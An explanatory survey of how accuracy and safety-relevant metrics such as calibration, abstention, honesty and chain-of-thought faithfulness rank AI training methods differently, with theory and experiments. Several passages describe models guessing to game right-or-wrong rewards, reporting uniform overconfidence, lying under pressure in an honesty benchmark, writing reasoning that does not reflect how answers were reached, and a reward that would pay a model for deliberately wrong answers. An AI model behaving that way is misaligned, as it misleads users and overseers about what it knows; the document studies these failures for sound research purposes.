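# When safety-relevant and capability metrics disagree about which training method wins

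## What it means for two metrics to rank training methods differently

AI developers choose between training methods by testing the models that each method produces. They usually score the models on accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy is a capability metric, which means it measures how well a model does a task. A safety-relevant metric measures a property that bears on whether people can trust or oversee the model, such as calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The two kinds of metric can rank the same methods differently. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early case. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a five-layer design from the 1990s, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy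 nearly matched.

The invented scores below show the pattern with three methods. Lower calibration error is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.15 |
| B | 74% | 0.05 |
| C | 70% | 0.09 |

Method A is more accurate than method B but less well calibrated, so the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. The same is true of A and C. The metrics agree on B and C, because B is better on both. In optimization terms, B dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every metric and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method dominates, which in this table is A and B. Being on the frontier is a weak recommendation, because the method with the highest accuracy is on it however bad its calibration is. Adding a metric can also put a dominated method on the frontier. For example, C would join if the table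 included robustness and C were the most robust of the three.

For longer lists, researchers summarize the agreement between two orderings with Kendall's tau. They take every pair of the *n* methods, count the pairs that both metrics put in the same order (concordant pairs, *n*<sub>c</sub>) and the pairs that the metrics put in opposite orders (discordant pairs, *n*<sub>d</sub>), and divide the difference by the total number of pairs:

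$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the table, one pair (B and C) is concordant and two are discordant, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses tau-b, a variant that corrects for ties.

Tau ignores the size of a gap, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of twenty points. It also depends heavily on which measure is used for the property of interest. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) ranked recommender models by effectiveness and by several measures of fairness. Across datasets, tau between effectiveness and fairness ran from −1 to −0.52 under one fairness measure and from 0.43 to 1 under another, so the two appeared to conflict under the first measure but not the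 second.

### Costs, dials and opposite rankings

People use the word "trade-off" for at least three situations, and the evidence needed for each is different.

Adding a safety step to an existing training recipe can lower accuracy, say from 80% to 78%. The developer then compares the model with and without the step and decides whether the gain in safety is worth the two-point drop.

A dial is a setting inside one method, such as weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small. Guo and colleagues varied weight decay on their 110-layer network and found that calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. A decision threshold, the score at which a classifier reports a positive case, is also a dial. In a constructed example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), raising the threshold from 0.280 to 0.568,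 with the underlying scores unchanged, cut the share of true cases found from 95% to 78% and increased the share of alarms that were correct from 35% to 70%.

Two metrics can rank two methods in opposite orders even when neither method makes the starting model worse. If the starting model had 60% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.20, then A and B both improved it on both metrics, but A still has the higher accuracy and B the lower calibration error. A training step can also worsen one metric without producing opposite rankings. Suppose a safety step changes A's accuracy from 80% to 78% and its calibration error from 0.15 to 0.04. The modified A is less accurate than before, but it now beats B on both metrics.

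Opposite rankings are hard to establish because a table with one row per method shows each method at only one setting. If A with more weight decay reached 76% accuracy and 0.04 calibration error, the rankings would no longer be opposite. A careful comparison therefore requires running each method over a range of settings before declaring a winner on either metric. Some settings affect only one of the metrics. When Baygin and colleagues rescaled a classifier's raw outputs by three different factors, accuracy stayed at 76.9%, while calibration error went from 0.106 to 0.013 and back up to 0.094. If A's poor calibration comes from the scale of its outputs, a single adjustment after training may remove most of it. Whether any method could score well on both metrics is a separate, mathematical question.

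### The properties and their usual measures

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that ranking yes-or-no classifiers by **accuracy** amounts to assuming that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, which is a poor assumption for a disease. Even two capability metrics can disagree. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that always answers "negative" is 99.0% accurate, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positive cases is 94.9% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the positive and negative cases, reverses the order, with 50.0% for the rule and 87.5% for the model.

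**Calibration** is perfect when, of all the answers a model gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. To estimate the departure from this ideal, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

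Here *n* is the number of answers, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, with a mean confidence of 0.86, and 150 of them are correct. The bin's accuracy is 0.75, which is 0.11 below its mean confidence, so the bin adds 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.022 to the total.

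Researchers can define a language model's confidence in different ways. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three: a probability that the model writes out, the probability that it assigns to its own answer being true, and the share of repeated samples that agree.

ECE has a blind spot that the **Brier score** covers. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* of each answer and its outcome *z<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

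$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A second model, equally accurate, reports 95% confidence on its correct answers and 30% on its wrong ones. Its ECE is worse, at 0.125, but its Brier score is much better, at about 0.03 compared with 0.21 for the first model. So two metrics can rank models differently even when they measure roughly the same property.

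Both measures depend on accuracy. Yang and colleagues considered a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q* and whose accuracy *a* is lower than *q*. The ECE is then *q* − *a*, so a more accurate model gets a better calibration score with no change in how it reports confidence. When they compared small and large models at matched accuracy, the calibration ranking reversed in 0% to 53% of cases, depending on the set-up. In the invented table, if A and B are overconfident in every bin, A's average confidence is 95% and B's is 79%. A is then six points more accurate than B and sixteen points more confident.

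**Abstention** means declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly to include both "I don't know" and replies that point out what is missing from the question. Some sources compute the abstention rate over all questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it only over questions that call for abstention, which Kirichenko and colleagues call abstention recall. A model that declined every question would have perfect recall, so recall needs to be read alongside the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions that the model declines.

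An honesty metric compares what a model states with what it represents as true, whereas an accuracy metric compares what it represents as true with the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They give a model a reason to state something false, such as a press statement to write, and record the claim it makes. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. A claim that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and the honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A model can therefore be honest but mistaken. It can also get a perfect honesty score by evading the questions, since evasion does not count as a lie.

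**Faithfulness** is the hardest of these properties to measure, because nobody can directly observe what produced an answer. Some researchers test it by cutting the written reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler, then checking whether the answer changes. *CASE* (2026) adds a test that keeps the reasoning fixed and changes the question, on the view that an answer that depends on the reasoning should stay the same.

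Another family of tests, which includes *CRoS* (2026), takes questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Among the cases in which the model switches to that answer, the score is the percentage in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 40 answers switch and 10 of the explanations acknowledge the hint, the score is 25%. These families of tests detect different failures. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that faithful reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, must actually be used, and must leave no shortcut from prompt to answer. A model could meet one of these conditions and fail another.

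Some faithfulness tests can conflict with accuracy simply because of how they define faithfulness. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, counts reasoning as faithful when the answer with reasoning differs from the answer without it. This scores a model as unfaithful if it can do an easy sum without reasoning, and as faithful if its reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one. When Mehta took a majority vote over five sampled answers instead of using a single answer, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems fell from 78% to 74.3%, while its faithfulness score rose from 0.270 to 0.891. However, the test scores each sampled answer separately, so taking more samples should not by itself change the average score, and such a large rise is hard to believe.

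Researchers usually measure **robustness** to two things, inputs altered on purpose and new data distributions. For altered inputs, they report robust accuracy, the share of test items on which the model stays correct under every alteration within some limit, such as a small change to each pixel of an image. They cannot try every alteration, so they run the strongest attacks they have, and a better attack may lower the figure later. For language models, a common equivalent is the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that get a forbidden response. For new distributions, researchers test on data from a different source, such as scans from a hospital that supplied no training data, and report either the accuracy there or the drop from the original test. These two figures can also rank methods differently. A method that falls from 90% to 80% drops more than one that falls from 75%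 to 72%, but it is still more accurate on the new data.

### What each training method rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word. It gives no special credit for a correct answer that is worded differently.

Learning from human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people choosing between pairs of answers. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method rewards whatever the raters liked, which may include a confident tone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. It trains the main model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model.

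Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with a program that checks the answer, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one question and compares each reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25, before any rescaling. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

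That gives some reason to expect trouble with abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn and found that RLVR lowered abstention recall. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that later reasoning models still abstained less well, relative to how well they answered, than instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

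In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) report opposite rankings of GRPO and DPO on two metrics, in a result that shows how fragile such findings can be. They trained models of four sizes on school mathematics and tested each on 200 questions. At the smallest size, 1.5 billion parameters, DPO led on accuracy by 31.5% to 25.0%, and GRPO led on a faithfulness score by 0.476 to 0.313. The accuracy gap is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. The faithfulness score checks whether the model's reasoning logically implies a reference explanation, but does not test whether that reasoning produced the answer. DPO was slightly ahead on a second score, for which a larger model graded the reasoning. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO led or tied on every measure. The GRPO runs also rewarded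 correct formatting alongside correct answers, so naming the algorithm does not fully describe what a model learned from.

### Where the choice of metric takes effect

Schneider and colleagues argue that how researchers measure uncertainty shapes which methods they develop, publish and deploy. A paper that compared methods A and B on accuracy alone would present A as an improvement, and its readers would not see that anything had got worse.

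Two metrics can also disagree about which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, to keep from a single training run. In one run by Guo and colleagues, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse. The checkpoint with the fewest errors was not the one with the best probabilities, so the selection rule determined which property the finished model would have. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) reports a similar conflict across a variety of models. It splits a model's loss into calibration error and refinement error, which later recalibration cannot repair, and finds that the two reach their minimums at different times. It proposes choosing the checkpoint with the lowest refinement error and then recalibrating it. The conflict is not universal, even among image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that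 some newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

The choice of metric can also affect which model a developer releases or recommends. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so a leaderboard sorted by accuracy would list o4-mini first. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. OpenAI argues that ranking models by accuracy alone encourages developers to build models that guess.

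## Theory: when accuracy and a safety property must conflict, and when they need not

Two metrics can rank training methods in opposite orders for different reasons. The data may make it impossible for any model to score well on both. Or a model that scores well on both may be possible, but the scoring rule gives more points to one that does badly on the safety property. Or the scoring rule may not measure the safety property, so a model does well or badly on it by chance. A developer needs to know which reason applies, because changing the reward cannot remove a conflict caused by the data.

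### Conflict in the data

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification task in which near-perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs forces low accuracy on altered ones. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and *d* + 1 features. The first feature is strong and matches the label with probability *p*. The other *d* features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution whose mean leans very slightly towards the label:

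$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose *p* is 95%, *η* is 0.04, and there are 10,000 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time.

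An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.08, cannot flip the strong feature, because its value is +1 or −1. But if the label is +1, the attacker can subtract 0.08 from every weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.04 to −0.04. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label. The averaging classifier's accuracy drops below 0.01%, while the classifier that uses the strong feature still gets 95%.

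Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes. Any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof needs only two numbers about the classifier. Let *u* be how often it goes against both kinds of feature when they point to the same label, and let *v* be how often it sides with the strong feature when they point to different labels. Without an attack, the weak features point to the true label. The classifier then makes a mistake if it goes against both kinds of feature when they agree, or if it follows the strong feature when that feature is wrong:

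$$\text{ordinary error} = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. The classifier is right if it sides with the strong feature when that feature is right, or if it goes against both when both are wrong:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = p\,v + (1-p)\,u$$

Robust accuracy depends mainly on *v*, but if the ordinary error is at most *δ*, then *v* is at most *δ*/(1 − *p*). Setting *u* to zero gives the bound on robust accuracy, and a larger *u* only tightens it, because *p* is at least one half.

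With *p* at 95%, the factor in front of *δ* is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. More training data would not raise these limits, since they apply even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

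Tsipras and colleagues also proved that two training methods rank in opposite orders on ordinary and robust accuracy in this task. A standard linear classifier trained on ordinary examples gets over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, which means training on the worst alteration of each example, the same kind of classifier gets *p* on both.

Results on real images partly follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training gave 92.2% ordinary accuracy and 0.1% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gave 86.5% and 57.8%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a small enough attack, adversarial training was ahead on both metrics, but by only 0.05 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

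The theorem depends on the two classes overlapping. In the constructed task, any set of feature values could have come from either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in image datasets do not overlap. They called data *r*-separated if examples from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. They proved that for *r*-separated data, there is a classifier that stays correct under every alteration up to size *r*.

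Their classifier assigns an image to whichever class has the nearest member. A picture of a dog is at distance zero from the dog class and at least 2*r* from every other class. If an attacker alters it by less than *r*, it is still within *r* of the dog class and more than *r* from every other class, so the label does not change.

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four datasets. The classifier needs a gap of at least twice the size of the attack.

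| Dataset | Usual attack size | Gap needed | Smallest gap between classes in the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

They left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN. Every dataset then passed the test, so they concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy in image classification is not intrinsic.

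The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. The proof requires the whole distribution to be separated, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only finite sets of images. With many features, a finite sample can be separated even when the distribution is not. In the constructed task with 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 on at least one feature, and the gap needed is only 0.16. Tens of thousands of examples from that task would therefore pass the same test easily, even though the conflict there is provably unavoidable.

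Human vision is probably better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, because people barely notice these alterations. Tsipras and colleagues accept this but point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, gaining the last few points of accuracy on those benchmarks may require giving up some robustness.

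Yang and colleagues have a more convincing argument about the networks that developers actually train. They tested TRADES, a training method that penalizes a network if its output changes near a training image. On CIFAR-10, one TRADES network was correct under attack on about 91% of the training images but only 49% of the test images, so much of its weakness was a failure to generalize. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised a TRADES network's ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the original network cannot have been at a limit set by the data.

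Some later theorists again argue that the conflict is inevitable. In *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treat a network's loss like a quantum wave function. They derive an inequality like Heisenberg's, in which the spread of the loss over pixel values and the spread of its gradient cannot both be small. But the inequality would also hold for an accurate and robust classifier, and they link it to accuracy with a schematic drawing instead of a proof. Their experiments are mixed. As they trained one network on MNIST for longer, its ordinary accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.6% and its accuracy under attack from 90.9% to 98.3%.

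There is also a theorem about calibration and false statements. Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors proved it in the technical paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. It applies to base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, and to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot work out a birthday that it has never seen. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often new questions will be about unseen facts. If *s* is that share, then with high probability

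$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \text{small terms}$$

Here *δ* measures miscalibration and is unrelated to the *δ* in the robustness theorem. It compares the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely with how often those responses occur in the training distribution. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, the small terms come to about 0.01. If *s* is 20%, the error rate and *δ* must add up to at least 0.19, so a base model can have an error rate below 19% only if it is miscalibrated. Ordinary pretraining discourages miscalibration, because whenever *δ* is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the training loss.

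A model can still avoid hallucinating by always answering "I don't know." Such a model is badly calibrated in this sense, but few users would mind, because *δ* concerns the probability of pieces of text, not the confidence the model reports. The word "error" also needs care, because in the 2024 framework from which this theorem developed, a fact is anything the source documents could contain, true or not (*Innovation*, 2026).

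### Conflict made by the scoring rule

After pretraining, developers can train a model to abstain, but the usual way of grading answers discourages abstaining. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so any answer that might be correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0.

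This is enough to produce opposite rankings. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can reliably answer the same 60 questions and can only guess at the other 40. The first model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 right by luck and scores 70, but also makes 30 false statements. Accuracy ranks the second model higher and the number of false statements ranks it lower, even though the models differ only in whether they guess.

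A penalty for errors changes the order. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score of answering is

$$q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 9, the chance must be above 90%. In the example, a penalty of *L* makes the second model's score 70 − 30*L*, which falls below 60 once *L* is more than one third. At a penalty of one third, the threshold for answering is 25%, the chance that a four-way guess is right. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, a penalty of about 0.04 points per error would have been enough to reverse the order.

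A grader can make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t* by setting the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). The OpenAI paper proposes stating *t* in the instructions for each question. (It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If the grader keeps the threshold secret, the conflict remains in another form. A model that answers whenever it is at least 50% sure does best under a penalty of 1 but loses to a more cautious model under a penalty of 9. If the question states the threshold, one model can adjust to it and do best under both penalties.

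Few of the benchmarks that developers compete on work this way. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten, and nine gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still reward guessing. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

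The ten benchmarks are a small selection from 2025, taken from two popular leaderboards plus two influential single benchmarks, so nine in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Abstention also means less on some of them, such as SWE-bench, where the task is to fix software, and IFEval, where the task is to write text that follows formatting instructions. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and his co-authors note that a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

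Changing the scoring rule may also fail to change the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examines why an earlier attempt to train with stated thresholds produced a model whose behavior did not depend on them. It traces much of the problem to a step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight sampled answers are wrong and two are abstentions, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives the abstentions a weight of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. A penalty of 9 makes both the raw differences and the standard deviation nine times as large, so the weights stay the same.

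The size of the penalty therefore has no effect on these weights. It can matter only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and He and colleagues found such groups were rare. They removed the division and reduced the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. Their model then abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at 90%. At the 90% threshold, about 81% of the answers it gave were correct, which was below the target.

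### When the score ignores the property

A reward for the final answer does not depend on how confident the model claims to be. If two models give the same answers, and one always reports 99% confidence while the other reports its real chance of being right, they earn the same reward. The reward does discourage written reasoning that leads to wrong answers, but a correct answer earns the same reward whether the written reasoning produced it or the model reached it in some other way and wrote the reasoning to accompany it.

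D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. Small, arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, then determine which of these models the developer gets. The models may behave very differently on anything the test does not cover.

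Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.6 with 2.5 infectious days and a rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 30%.

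D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem with real data. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. The models differed only in which gene variant represented each group of closely correlated variants. All of them did about equally well on British test data, but their results varied much more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so the British results were almost no help in predicting which model would work best elsewhere.

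To help tell underspecification from a conflict in the data, a developer can repeat the training several times with different random starting points and measure the safety property each time. If the data force a conflict, the models should all have the same defect, but if the training process is underspecified, they should differ. A wide spread in the safety property at equal accuracy suggests that a safer model is available without losing accuracy. It also means that a difference between two training methods may be due to chance if each was run only once.

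D'Amour and colleagues did not test the stated confidence or written reasoning of modern language models, so applying their idea to these is an inference from the form of the reward. Training can also change a property that the reward does not depend on. For example, training for correct answers alters the same network that produces the confidence statements, so those statements can drift.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

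If a reward ignores calibration, the obvious remedy is to add a term for it. The risk is that the new term creates a conflict of its own. A model could obtain perfect calibration by giving answers that it knows are wrong and reporting 0% confidence in them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved that a suitable combination avoids this. Their reward is the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the answer's Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence *c*:

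$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Suppose that an answer has probability *p* of being right. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)², and otherwise it is −*c*². The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The term (*c* − *p*)² is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. That leaves *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the model scores 0.36 with the first and 0.09 with the second when it states its confidence honestly. It scores 0 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence. Accuracy and calibration therefore reach their best values together.

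Other penalties for miscalibration can fail here, even if they too encourage honest confidence once the model has chosen its answer. The logarithmic penalty is a common example. It charges −ln *c* when the answer is right and −ln(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\log}] = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The next table gives the best expected reward for answers with different chances of being right. The first row is the deliberately wrong answer.

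| Chance of being right | Squared-error penalty alone | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A model that maximized this reward would therefore deliberately answer hard questions wrongly. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range in which this happens but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Without a reward for correctness, even the squared penalty has this fault, as the second column shows. Damani and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that trained models only for calibration.

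The general condition follows from how the best expected reward changes with *p*. Let *S*(*p*, 1) be the penalty for stating confidence *p* when the answer is right, *S*(*p*, 0) the penalty when it is wrong, and *λ* the reward for a correct answer. A more likely answer is always worth more if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) < \lambda$$

For squared error, the left side is (1 − *p*)² − *p*², or 1 − 2*p*, which is below 1 for every *p* above zero. The condition therefore holds when a correct answer earns 1 point, but any heavier weight on the calibration penalty would break it for small *p*. If a developer doubled the penalty, for example, the best expected reward would become *p*(2*p* − 1). That is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so the model would again score higher by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence.

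The proof describes the model that would maximize the reward, but training may not find it. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the tasks they trained for stayed close to what ordinary training achieved, while calibration improved greatly. The reward also does not teach abstention, because *p*² is never negative and so answering with honest low confidence is always at least as good as declining for zero points. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

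The method works for calibration because a program can check whether each answer was right and compare the result with the stated confidence. Faithfulness can't be checked this way, so a developer who wants to reward it has to use an indirect test, which a model may learn to pass without becoming more faithful.

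## Experiments on calibration, abstention and honesty

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Preference training can also leave a model badly calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared several versions of two open models, one from Llama 3.1 and one from Olmo 2, and the plain DPO version had the worst calibration in both cases. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one constant after training, reduced the calibration error, and extra fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced it most.

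Since 2025, most experiments have studied RLVR, whose usual right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the model's confidence.

### How training for correct answers changes confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its response. On five sets of test problems, they report these averages:

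| Measure | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Positive calibration error (lower is better) | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.796 | 0.749 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) improved, but it can fall simply because accuracy rises, so Ma and colleagues also report positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Positive calibration error got worse, and so did AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

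The AUROC result is probably the most reliable sign of damage, because some of the other numbers are inconsistent. Under the published formula, positive calibration error is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, but the value reported after training does. Perhaps the researchers divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all answers. ECE also cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which would be about 0.38 if average confidence on these problems were 0.98. The confidence figures may come from other data or another calculation.

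Ma and colleagues also asked the model to write down its confidence. By this measure, training improved ECE (from 0.435 to 0.372) and positive calibration error (from 0.426 to 0.363), but AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. After training, every measure of confidence they used was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

An experiment by Damani and colleagues shows the change in confidence more clearly. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37.

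That fall in ECE is misleading. The trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, exactly the values for a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. It had apparently learned to do this on every question. On six other sets of questions, training raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 but barely changed accuracy (53.3% before and 53.9% after), so the rise must come from the confidence that the model reported.

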